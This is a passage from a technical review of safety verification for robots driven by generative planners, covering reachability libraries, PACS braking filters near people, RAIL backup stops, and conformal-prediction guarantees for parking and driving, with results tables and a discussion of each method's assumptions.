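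The rule for choosing a stored plan has no distance limit, so it always returns a plan, even if it is far from the new one. A designer could add a limit and, when no stored plan is close enough, make the robot wait, ask for another sample or verify the new plan. Verification would take about two minutes for a planar quadcopter, which is too long in flight.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of similarity, because the rule compares waypoints at the same time step. If the robot moves at 1 m/s along a straight path, a plan that follows the same path one second later is 1 m away at every step. A plan that runs parallel to the path, 1 m to the side and possibly beyond a narrow obstacle, is the same distance away.

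### Computing time

Nath and colleagues ran the verifier on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. The table gives the time to compute the reachable sets for one 100-step plan. The start box shows how far the start position could vary in each direction.

| Robot | State variables | Model of motion | Start box | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 4 | equation | ±1.5 | 101 |
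| Wheeled robot | 4 | learned | ±1.5 | 52 |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | equation | ±0.15 | 123 |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | learned | ±0.05 | 60 |
| 3D quadcopter | 12 | equation | ±0.1 | 2,153 |

Computing the 3D quadcopter's sets took 17 times as long as computing the planar one's because the 3D model has twice as many state variables. At 36 minutes per plan, checking 60 sampled plans one after another would take a day and a half, although a designer can verify several in parallel. The learned quadcopter model took less time, but its test was also easier, with disturbances of at most 0.01 instead of 0.25.

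The reachable sets do not need to be recomputed when the obstacles change, because they depend only on the plan, the controller, the disturbances and the start. In one experiment, Nath and colleagues divided a large start area into a grid and computed the reachable sets for one plan from each cell. They then took 0.12 seconds to check all the stored sets against a new arrangement of obstacles. The check showed which cells still had a safe plan. A robot in any other cell would need a new plan or a safe way to stop.

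Neural controllers remain difficult to verify, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to nonlinear equations of motion. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared their verifier with five others on 12 standard tasks. Theirs handled ten, more than any other, but none of the six could settle the task with a 12-state quadcopter. Nath and colleagues had an advantage because they could design and train a small controller for their own quadcopter, while the standard tasks come with fixed controllers.

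Much faster tools now exist for some of these problems. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) computed reachable sets for a 12-state quadcopter in 0.14 seconds and for six linked quadcopters, with 72 state variables, in 0.20 seconds. Chou also worked on SaGe-MP, and both projects used the same model of graphics card. The tests differ, with the newer ones using time steps of 0.02 seconds instead of 0.05, so the figures do not measure a speed-up on the same problem. But they suggest that a robot may soon be able to verify new plans as needed and rely less on a library.

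Shen and Chou also train networks to be easier to verify by adding a penalty for large reachable sets to the training loss. This gave much tighter sets with only slightly worse tracking and prediction. Verifying long runs remained difficult. For a neural controller in continuous time, the computed sets had about 1.9 times the volume of sampled ones over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These ratios exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the start set into eight parts reduced this share to 24%.

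### Where the assumptions can fail

The certificate assumes that the equation of motion is accurate and that disturbances stay within the stated limit. Majumdar and Tedrake's flight tests include a failure caused by a slightly inaccurate model. Their aeroplane stayed inside its funnel in all 30 flights of one gentle manoeuvre, then flew through 14 of 15 obstacle courses without touching anything. In the other course, it clipped a pole after the planner chose an aggressive manoeuvre that needed more movement from the control surfaces than they could provide. The funnel calculation had ignored this limit to save time.

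SaGe-MP's training penalises commands beyond the robot's limits but does not rule them out, so the verified model has to cap excessive commands as the real motors would. Otherwise, the same kind of failure can occur. If the model of the robot's motion is learned, the proof covers that model, and it extends to the real robot only if the disturbance bound is large enough to include the model's errors.

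A robot can detect some of these failures by checking at each step whether it is still inside its reachable set. Majumdar and Tedrake's general algorithm does this and picks a new funnel if the aeroplane has left the old one. SaGe-MP's published algorithm doesn't make this check, although it already stores the boxes needed for it.

The map also has to be correct. The fast recheck can handle obstacles that have moved since the library was built, but only if the robot's sensors have detected them, and it assumes they stay still for the rest of the run. The reachable sets describe the robot only at time steps, which are 0.1 seconds apart for the wheeled robot. At 1 m/s, it travels 10 cm between steps, so the obstacles need some padding. Shen and Chou's continuous-time method also encloses the motion between steps.

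The start sets allow the position to vary but fix every other state variable exactly, including the speed and the heading or tilt. The certificate therefore covers a planar quadcopter that starts 10 cm from the expected position, but not one that starts in the right place while drifting at 1 cm/s. No real robot starts with exactly the right speed, so a practical certificate would need to allow a range of values for every state variable, which would make the reachable sets larger and verification slower.

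This also prevents the robot from following one certified plan after another. Majumdar and Tedrake join two manoeuvres only if the end of one funnel fits inside the start of the next. In SaGe-MP's experiments, disturbances leave some uncertainty about the robot's speed at the end of a plan, but the start set for the next plan allows no uncertainty in speed. As tested, each certificate therefore covers a single run, which lasts 5 seconds for the quadcopters and 10 seconds for the wheeled robot.

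## PACS: checking each motion and braking along the planned path

SaGe-MP verifies a whole run before the robot moves and assumes that obstacles stay still until the run ends. A person working beside a robot arm would break that assumption almost at once. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) introduces path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which verifies only the next moment of motion together with a braking manoeuvre that could follow it, and repeats this check up to a thousand times a second. The method is called path-consistent because the robot brakes along the path it was already following.

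PACS works with diffusion policies, generative planners trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. A policy takes camera images and joint angles and returns a short series of actions called a chunk. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes new images and draws another chunk. On the real arm, each chunk had 16 actions, and the robot executed six of them, nominally 33 milliseconds each, before drawing the next.

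### From a chunk to a checked motion

Each action is a change in the joint angles. PACS adds these changes to the arm's current position to get waypoints $\hat q_0, \dots, \hat q_h$, and then computes the fastest motion that passes through all of them:

$$\min\; t_h \quad\text{subject to}\quad q(t_k) = \hat q_k \;\text{ for } k = 0,\dots,h,$$

within limits on joint angle, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Earlier filters of this kind accepted only a single goal at which the arm comes to rest. With a chunk, they would have to stop at every waypoint or skip some.

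While the arm moves, PACS repeats a safety step:

1. Measure the positions of people and other moving objects.
2. Build a test motion from a short piece of the planned motion and a full stop along the same path.
3. Compute the space that the arm and each person could occupy, from now until the arm stands still.
4. If the test motion passes, execute the short piece. If it fails, execute the last stop that passed.

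The computed sets cover whole time intervals, including the motion between waypoints. They also allow for small deviations from the arm's planned motion, so the certificate covers the motion the arm actually makes. As with SaGe-MP, the size of the generative model doesn't affect the check.

### A verified stop always in reserve

The guarantee, proved by induction, is that at every safety step the arm has a verified stop it can begin immediately. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) gave the proof for robots that learn by trial and error. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to allow gentle contact.

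The arm starts at rest, so the claim holds at the first step. Suppose it holds at some step. If the new test motion passes, the arm executes the short piece, and the stop at the end of that motion becomes the new reserve. If the test motion fails, the arm begins the old stop, and the rest of that stop is the reserve for the next step. In both cases the claim holds at the next step, so it holds at every step.

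A reserve stop stays valid without another check because the original check covered everything the person could do until the arm stopped, so a failed search for a new motion only delays the task. In SafeStreamingFlow, by contrast, the safety filter had no certified action left when its solver failed.

For a rough idea of the distances involved, suppose an arm moves straight towards a person at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$. The person may approach at up to $v_h$, and the sensors may be wrong by $e$. The arm can stop before contact if the gap is at least

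$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + v_h\,\frac{v}{a} + e.$$

With $a = 5$ m/s², $v_h = 1.6$ m/s and $e = 2$ cm, the arm needs 44 cm of clearance at 1 m/s and about 21 cm at 0.5 m/s. If a person is standing still 30 cm away, the arm can move at no more than about 0.7 m/s, because the check has to allow for the person suddenly approaching.

### Safety near people

PACS uses one of two definitions of safety, both from an industrial standard for robots that work with people. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must stop before contact is possible. A person can still walk into the stopped arm, which counts as safe. Under power and force limiting, the arm may touch someone while moving if its kinetic energy is below a limit for the part of the body it touches.

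The energy limit also depends on whether the arm could trap the person against a table or between two of its own links. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which safe contact forces were up to 20 times higher for a body part that was free to move away than for a trapped one. For a handover task, Römer and colleagues set limits of 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for a trapped one. For feeding, they set a limit of 0.001 joules, based on contact with the eye. If the arm has an effective mass of 4 kg at the point of contact, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 cm/s.

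Thumm and colleagues tested their energy limits on a real arm by driving it into a force gauge, taking five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. No measurement exceeded the corresponding force limit. These tests covered the first impact. To limit the clamping force that follows, the robot must also react to the contact, and their robot did so within 100 milliseconds.

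The proof depends on several assumptions:

- **Human motion.** People stay within set limits on speed and acceleration. Thumm and Althoff allow 2 m/s and Thumm and colleagues 1.6 m/s, both citing the same safety standard. With the higher figure, the 44 cm gap above becomes 52 cm. Someone who flings out an arm can exceed either speed.
- **Sensing.** The system measures people's positions with a bounded error and a known maximum delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system. The proof does not cover a hand that the sensors miss entirely.
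- **Tracking.** The arm's controller follows the planned motion to within a known error.
- **Contact.** For power and force limiting, Thumm and colleagues also assume that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact. Otherwise the person's own speed would add to the impact.

### Why the arm stays on its path

A barrier function filter may push the arm sideways, away from a person. The cameras may then record the scene from a position that appears in no demonstration, which makes the policy's next chunk of actions less reliable. Braking keeps the arm on its planned path and changes only the time at which it reaches each point. PC-Diffuser applies the same idea to cars by correcting only their speed.

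Slowing the arm could itself produce unfamiliar inputs if the policy received its speed, so Römer and colleagues recommend giving the policy only images and joint angles. Their simulated policy still received speed indirectly, through the difference between positions at the last two time steps.

The simulations used three tasks from the robomimic benchmark: lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. A sphere moved across the tabletop in fixed patterns. The results table gives the share of 100 runs in which the robot completed the task.

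| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gripper controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS motion planning, braking off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier function filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| One action at a time, no contact | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| One action at a time, gentle contact | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PACS, no contact | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
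| PACS, gentle contact | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Römer and colleagues report an advantage of up to 68% over reactive methods such as barrier functions. This figure is in percentage points, the difference between the averages of 0.72 and 0.04. The baseline never completes two of the three tasks, so it may suit this setup badly. The gap on the real arm was smaller.

Braking had almost no effect on success, which averaged 0.70 with braking off. Planning a motion through the whole chunk raised success by 28 points compared with handling one action at a time.

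The original controller's average task success was about 20 points higher than that of PACS. The original controller moves the gripper directly, while PACS controls the joints. Römer and colleagues attribute the large drop on Square to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles. Switching a robot from the original controller to PACS would therefore lower its task success, even though the braking itself lowers it very little.

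### Three tasks with people

A real Franka arm performed three tasks. It sorted red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones, it picked blocks from a moving hand, and it put a fork with food into a mouth. Sorting allowed no contact, while the other two tasks allowed contact below the energy limits. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a cut-out mouth. Römer and colleagues also ran the feeding task with a real person but report no success rate for those runs.

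Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task, and each row of the table covers 30 runs per setting. SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, also takes written instructions and generates its chunks by flow matching.

| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in violation, no filter | Time in violation, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% | 0% |
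| Handover, diffusion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% | 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% | 0% |

Every unfiltered run violated the safety rule at some point, while none of the 120 runs with PACS did. Römer and colleagues count a violation whenever the arm could have touched the person with too much energy, given the assumed limits on human motion, whether or not it actually hit anyone. The runs test whether the software works as intended, but the proof's assumptions about sensing and human speed need separate tests.

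Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a barrier function filter only on sorting. PACS succeeded in 80% of runs and the barrier function in 43%, a difference too large to put down to chance with 30 runs each. The recorded paths support their explanation that PACS slowed the arm on its usual routes, while the barrier function often pushed it into areas from which the policy struggled to recover.

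A PACS safety step took 0.20 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.64 for the barrier function. Computing a new motion from a chunk took about 5 milliseconds. With nobody at the table, PACS finished a sorting test in 21.7 seconds, compared with 25.2 for the standard controller. PACS was faster because it plans the fastest motion that the joint limits allow. Both succeeded in 93% of runs.

### RAIL: a separate backup planner

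*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) had already paired diffusion policies with verified stops. The method, Reachability-Aided Imitation Learning, checks the part of a plan that the robot is about to execute, which was 8 or 16 of 32 actions in tests with a robot arm. If this part is clear of obstacles, a conventional planner looks for a stopping manoeuvre that could follow it. The robot accepts the new actions only if the planner finds one, and otherwise falls back on the previous stopping manoeuvre. The safety argument uses the same induction as for PACS.

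RAIL's backup planner computes its own stopping path, which may differ from the policy's path. Jung and colleagues also assume that all obstacles stay still. Each plan took 0.42 seconds on the real arm, and a person moving at 1.6 m/s could cover 67 cm in that time.

To cover the motion between time steps, Jung and colleagues bound how far each joint could turn, given a maximum acceleration. They take this maximum from the demonstrations and add a small margin. The proof therefore does not cover a motion whose acceleration exceeds this limit.

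The tests included a maze and a task in which an arm moved a can among clutter. In the table, "safe success" means the robot finished without breaking any safety rule. ACT is another policy that predicts chunks of actions.

| Task and policy | Success | Safe success | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, diffusion | 100% | 15% | 470 |
| Large maze, diffusion with RAIL | 95% | 95% | 532 |
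| Can, diffusion | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Can, diffusion with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| Can, ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| Can, ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

The maze results exaggerate RAIL's benefit, because Jung and colleagues deliberately used training data that contained collisions. The can task is a harder test because the unfiltered policies had learned to push clutter aside, which RAIL forbids. On that task, RAIL raised safe success for the diffusion policy but lowered it for ACT.

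RAIL did better with more frequent checks. Across eight versions of the diffusion policy, it raised safe success by an average of 9.25 points when the robot executed eight actions at a time and 2.25 points when it executed 16. For ACT, safe success rose by an average of 2 points with eight actions and fell by an average of 7.2 with 16.

Römer and colleagues argue that RAIL's corrections distort the policy's actions and so reduce its success. The drop from 78% to 68% is consistent with this, but they did not run RAIL on their own tasks. Part of the drop comes from the ban on pushing clutter, which would affect any filter that enforced it.

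### When standstill is not a safe state

Ku and Lyu object to PACS and RAIL, arguing that a fallback such as emergency braking can itself be hazardous or overly disruptive in dense traffic. The induction requires an end state that stays safe without further action, and a car stopped in a fast lane is not in such a state because the next driver may hit it.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars that have to end a trip early. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, and the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop. Setting off again can also be risky, because other drivers expect the stopped car to stay where it is.

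Stops can cause harm without a crash. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) analyses public records of self-driving cars whose fallback stops obstructed traffic and interfered with emergency services. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections during a major 2025 power outage in San Francisco.

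The objection matters little for PACS in its intended setting, because a robot arm bolted to a table can stand still indefinitely, nothing drives into it from behind, and industrial standards already treat a full stop as safe. PC-Diffuser can also leave a car stopped in traffic, although its diffusion model can adapt the rest of the plan to the lower speed.

The induction could in principle work for a car with a different end state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. The reserve manoeuvre would include a lane change and last many seconds, and the check would have to cover everything other drivers might do in that time. The other cars' reachable sets would soon fill the road, and few manoeuvres would pass the check.

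Some robots cannot simply stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid robot would lose its balance if an emergency stop cut its power. It needs a controller that brings it to a stable posture, and the paper trains a neural network to predict whether that controller will succeed from the current state. This prediction is weaker than the reachability proof behind PACS.

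### Freezing

The induction proves that the arm never moves unsafely, but an arm that never moves also meets this guarantee. In the freezing robot problem, a robot stays still because its planner judges every way forward unsafe. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that performance suffers well before the robot stops completely. It cites one study of robots in crowds in which performance was three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

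Thumm and colleagues measured how much less a robot arm gets done under different safety rules. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, within the arm's workspace. They simulated the arm's response to these recordings and computed how much of its unrestricted motion it completed.

| Safety rule | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
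| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% |
| Allow gentle contact, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Allow gentle contact, separating free contact from clamping | 92.6% |

These figures are for a blunt tool. On a real arm, the second and fourth rules gave 55.9% and 93.7%, so most of the lost work came from forbidding all contact. Tasks that tolerate light contact can recover much of it. The sorting task in PACS forbids contact. Successful runs with a person at the table took 32.6 seconds on average, about 11 seconds longer than in the test with nobody there. The two setups also differed in other ways, so braking may explain only part of the delay.

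Allowing gentle contact helps less when someone stays in the way. In one of Thumm and Althoff's simulations with random goals, the arm reached its goal in about 65% of episodes. About 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the route, and about 10% ended when the person touched the stopped arm.

PACS cannot steer around a person either, because its filter changes only the timing of the planned motion. In its tests, the arm had chances to continue because the sphere and the people moved, but a box left on the path would keep it stopped. Römer and colleagues leave static and nearly static obstacles to future work and suggest planning a new path around them.

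A policy may also get unstuck by drawing another sample. In one of RAIL's runs, the diffusion policy repeatedly generated unsafe plans until it found a safe one through a narrow gap. The arm stayed safe while it waited, but conflicts like this contributed to nearly doubling the time needed to move the can.

Barrier functions can do better here because they can move the arm around an obstacle. *VLSA* (2025) added a barrier-function filter to a vision-language-action model and raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% when the robot controlled only the gripper's position. The robot also got stuck on obstacles less often. But more than a fifth of the runs still had a collision, so the filter did not provide the safety that PACS guarantees under its assumptions.

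Training with the filter switched on is another way to reduce freezing. In a second simulation by Thumm and Althoff, a person always blocked the shortest route. The robot trained without the filter did not learn to go around the person, but the one trained with it discovered the detour by trial and error. A diffusion policy that only imitates demonstrations would need examples of such detours in its training data.

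## JEPA-Shield: statistical guarantees from held-out data

PACS relies on an accurate model of the arm and an assumed limit on how fast people move. A robot that plans from camera images may have neither an equation for its own motion nor a trustworthy bound on its prediction errors. Conformal prediction replaces such a bound with a margin computed from the prediction model's errors on held-out data. Designers can easily measure these errors, but not the quantity needed for Guo and colleagues' bound on guidance error.

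### The 95th smallest of 99 errors

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. Suppose a model predicts a robot's path, and the designer has 99 recorded trajectories for calibration. Each gets an error score, such as the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. The designer sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as the margin, with

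$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 18 cm, the margin is 18 cm.

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the next trajectory is exchangeable with the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The error lies within the margin if it is among the 95 smallest, which happens with probability 95%. This holds however accurate the model is, so a poor model gets a valid but wide margin. With fewer than 19 trajectories, $k$ is larger than $n$ and no finite margin provides the guarantee.

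The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, so an unlucky set of 99 trajectories could give a margin that covers only 90% of new cases. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a stricter formula whose guarantee holds for the particular calibration set used, except with a small probability $\delta$. The formula replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha - \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, this requires at least 600 trajectories. With 1,000, the margin is the 989th smallest error, compared with the 951st under the standard formula.

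*Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of the idea to diffusion planning. Its system, PlanCP, retrains Diffuser with an extra penalty on a high quantile of its prediction errors, then calibrates an interval for the reward that a plan will earn. The average score across three mazes rose from 119.5 to 125.3, and the interval narrowed in two of them. But the interval covers only reward, so it doesn't guarantee that a plan is safe. The formula also cuts off 10% of cases at each end, so it covers about 80%, not the 90% that Sun and colleagues state. In two of the mazes the average reward was below the interval, which could happen if a few of the excluded runs went very badly.

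### A tube around the predicted motion

JEPA-Shield, which Kim and colleagues introduced in November 2026, calibrates motion instead of reward. It parks a car or a tractor-trailer using images from above. Its central component is a world model, a network that predicts a compressed description of future images from past images and a candidate sequence of actions. JEPA-Shield evaluates a candidate as follows:

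1. The world model predicts the future descriptions, and a second network converts them into positions and headings.
2. Another network marks the unsafe areas in the current image.
3. The system puts a tube around the predicted motion and evaluates each constraint at the worst point in the tube.
4. A shield keeps the longest opening part of the candidate that the vehicle could follow with a safe stop. If even the first block of actions fails, the vehicle uses a stop that it has already checked, as in PACS.

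Candidates come from a planner that Kim and colleagues describe as diffusion-inspired. It adds noise to a sequence of actions, averages the noisy versions with more weight on the better ones, and repeats this with less noise. It has no trained denoising network, so it is not a generative planner in the sense used for the other systems. The shield could check a generative planner's action sequences in the same way.

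The error score for a whole recorded trajectory is

$$R = \max_{h,d}\; \frac{|x_{h,d} - \hat x_{h,d}|}{\sigma_{h,d}},$$

where $x_{h,d}$ and $\hat x_{h,d}$ are the actual and predicted values of coordinate $d$ after $h$ blocks of actions. The scale $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest error for that coordinate and time in the training data. It allows the tube to widen with time. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and $\alpha = 0.05$, the 951st smallest score becomes the multiplier $\hat q$, and the tube extends $\hat q\,\sigma_{h,d}$ to each side. If $\hat q$ were 0.8 and $\sigma$ were 5 cm after one second and 40 cm after six, the tube would extend 4 cm and then 32 cm.

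Using one score per trajectory makes the 95% guarantee apply to the whole motion. The car's plans have 32 blocks of 0.2 seconds. If each block had its own 95% margin and the errors were independent, the car would stay within all 32 margins only 19% of the time.

A small error in the angle between the tractor and the trailer can move the back of the trailer a long way, so the shield checks every trailer position that the tube allows, even when the predicted path is nearly straight.

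The safety theorem gives a 95% guarantee at the ends of blocks. It requires a safe first stop, a map that includes every unsafe area, and a final plan that is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. The vehicle must also carry out the plan without replanning. In the tests, the vehicle replanned after every block and the map came from a network whose errors the calibration does not cover, so the theorem does not apply directly to the tested system.

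### Parking results

Kim and colleagues ran 96 scenarios in each of three simulated settings, one of them a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. The table shows how often the vehicle parked without a violation.

| Method | Car | Tractor-trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 9.4% | 0% | 30.2% |
| World model, given an image of the goal | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
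| World model with a learned safety penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| JEPA-Shield without the tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

With the learned penalty, a form of guidance, 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of runs broke a constraint in the three settings. Without the shield, 34.4% of tractor-trailer runs did. The shield without the tube still allowed some violations in the first two settings, while the full system had none. A theorem with $\alpha = 0.05$ would allow more failures than that, but leaving the tube does not always mean hitting something, and frequent replanning lets the vehicle correct its errors.

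The shield turned most of the unsafe tractor-trailer runs into successes, but it also left more vehicles unparked. Without the shield, 58 of the 96 runs succeeded, 33 were unsafe, and 5 ended safely but unparked. With the full system, 79 succeeded, 17 ended safely but unparked, and none were unsafe.

Adding the tube raised the number of successful runs across the three settings from 239 to 255, perhaps because it prevented collisions, which count as failures. A much wider tube would close off tight parking spaces, but the tests used only one value of $\alpha$, so they do not show how wide the tube would have to be for this to happen.

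### When the planner picks the best of many

A conformal margin covers an average new case, but the candidate a planner selects to execute is not an average one. If the planner compares 50 independent candidates, each with a 95% chance of staying in its tube, the chance that at least one leaves its tube is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

If the planner's choice is unrelated to the prediction errors, the chosen plan still fails 5% of the time. But a planner looks for short, efficient routes, and a candidate can look efficient because the model is wrong about it. For example, the model may underestimate how far a trailer swings out, so a tight turn appears to fit. If candidates with large errors always looked best, the planner would choose one 92% of the time.

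JEPA-Shield examines up to 3,840 candidates in each planning cycle, then averages them into a new plan. Its calibration data contain the recorded actions of experts and controllers, not plans that its own planner selected. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not hold simultaneously for all candidates and that the selected plan must itself satisfy exchangeability, but they do not prove that it does.

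A simple remedy is to divide the error rate among the candidates. For 50 fixed candidates, each would need 99.9% coverage, which requires at least 999 calibration trajectories. For 3,840 candidates, about 77,000 trajectories would be needed, and the margin would be the largest error among those trajectories.

A planner whose choice depends only weakly on the data needs a smaller correction. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) studies the related problem of choosing among several prediction sets for the same outcome. If $\eta$ and $\tau$ bound how strongly the choice depends on the data, each set needs a starting coverage of $1-(\alpha-\tau)e^{-\eta}$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this is 97.6%. A planner that searches hard for the best candidate would have a large $\eta$, so it would gain little from this result.

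### Calibrating on the selected trajectory

In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) include the selection in the calibration. They run the complete planner on each recorded scene and measure the error only after it has chosen a trajectory. The number of candidates no longer matters, because each scene contributes only the chosen trajectory.

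The score compares the clearance $\hat m$ that the system predicts for the chosen trajectory with the clearance $h$ that it would have had, given how the traffic actually moved:

$$s = \hat m - h.$$

A positive score means the prediction was too optimistic. Chang and Ahmed compute $h$ with a formula for rectangular vehicles that never exceeds the true distance between them. They take the largest score in each drive session, because moments from the same drive are too similar to count as separate cases. The conformal quantile $\hat q$ of these session scores is the correction, and the certified clearance is $\hat m - \hat q$. If the predicted clearance is 2 m and the correction is 1.43 m, the certified clearance is 0.57 m.

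The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true clearance is at least the certified one at every evaluated moment of a new session. It has two assumptions:

- **A fixed procedure.** The designer settles every step that affects the chosen trajectory before calibration and does not change it afterwards.
- **Exchangeable sessions.** New drives come from the same mixture of conditions as the calibration drives.

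Chang and Ahmed tested the method on 300 nuPlan sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, using half for calibration and half for testing. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, proposed 15 four-second trajectories for each scene. The "single forecast" rows use one prediction of the traffic, while the "worst tenth" rows average the clearance over the worst 10% of sampled predictions. A plan counts as certified if its certified clearance is zero or more.

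| Predicted clearance from | Target coverage | Correction | Actual coverage | Plans certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Worst tenth | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| Worst tenth | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

Both forecasts give valid certificates, but the cautious one gives far more of them. The single forecast sometimes overestimates the clearance by metres, and the resulting correction penalises every plan, including those on empty roads. The cautious forecast lowers the estimated clearance mainly where traffic is hard to predict.

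The guarantee limits how often a plan is both certified and unsafe, not the failure rate among certified plans. With 95% coverage and 40.7% of plans certified, up to 12% of the certified plans could fail without violating the guarantee. The observed rates were much lower. With 90% target coverage, 1 of 103 certified plans failed with the single forecast and 3 of 131 with the cautious forecast.

Each session contributed only one scene, so the experiment did not test the correction for repeated moments in a drive. The other road users were recorded responding to a different car, and they might have moved differently around the chosen trajectory. Chang and Ahmed also ran a related selection rule in 50 simulated drives with continual replanning, but without calibration, and they claim no guarantee for those drives.

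Even a small change to the planner can invalidate the certificate. JEPA-Shield compared PDM-Closed's own selection rule with one that considers clearance first, and the two picked different trajectories in about 90% of scenes. A margin calibrated for one rule would therefore mostly describe trajectories that the other does not choose.

### Covering every feasible plan at once

Another way to solve the selection problem is to make the score cover every plan the planner might choose. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) does this for robots whose designers have only an approximate model of their dynamics. The score for a planning problem is the largest deviation between predicted and actual motion over all control sequences that solve the problem under the approximate model. Any planner can then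 use the resulting margin $\hat q$ by enlarging every obstacle and shrinking the goal region by that amount.

If a car moves 20% slower than its model predicts, then on a straight route of 15 units it ends 3 units behind its predicted position. With a margin of 3, an obstacle of radius 1 grows to radius 4, and a goal of radius 5 shrinks to radius 2. With a margin above 5, the goal disappears, so no plan can be certified.

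Natraj and colleagues tested this kind of car and a planar quadcopter with a learned model and random disturbances. Each faced random arrangements of five round obstacles, with 100 problems for calibration and 100 for testing. As they raised the required probability from 30% to 90%, the planner solved fewer of the tightened problems, a decline they describe as moderate, but the plans it found became more reliable. When the planner found a solution, the quadcopter completed its task about 80% of the time at the 30% setting and 100% of the time at the 90% setting, compared with about 55% for plans that ignored the model's errors.

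These completion rates exclude problems for which the planner found no plan. As with the driving certificate, the theorem bounds failures as a share of all problems, so the failure rate among the plans the planner returns could in principle be higher than the bound.

The worst deviation over all feasible control sequences is also impractical to compute, so the experiments used the worst of ten sequences from a random planner. An eleventh sequence from the same planner would deviate more than all ten with a probability of about 9%, and a planner that searches differently could produce larger deviations. The margin in the experiments is therefore an estimate of the one in the theorem, and the selection problem remains in a milder form.

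### When new cases stop resembling the old

All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration data. Suppose a robot leaves its tube in 1% of runs on dry floors and 41% on wet ones. If a tenth of the calibration runs were on wet floors, the overall failure rate is 5%, as intended. In a building where half the floors are wet, the same robot with the same margin fails in 21% of runs.

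In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) adapt the margin to conditions the robot can measure, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model to generate prediction errors typical of those conditions, compute the usual quantile from these synthetic errors, and add a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors. If every synthetic error can be paired with a real one at most 5 cm larger, an extra 5 cm restores the guarantee. The designer has to estimate that difference from data collected under the new conditions or similar ones.

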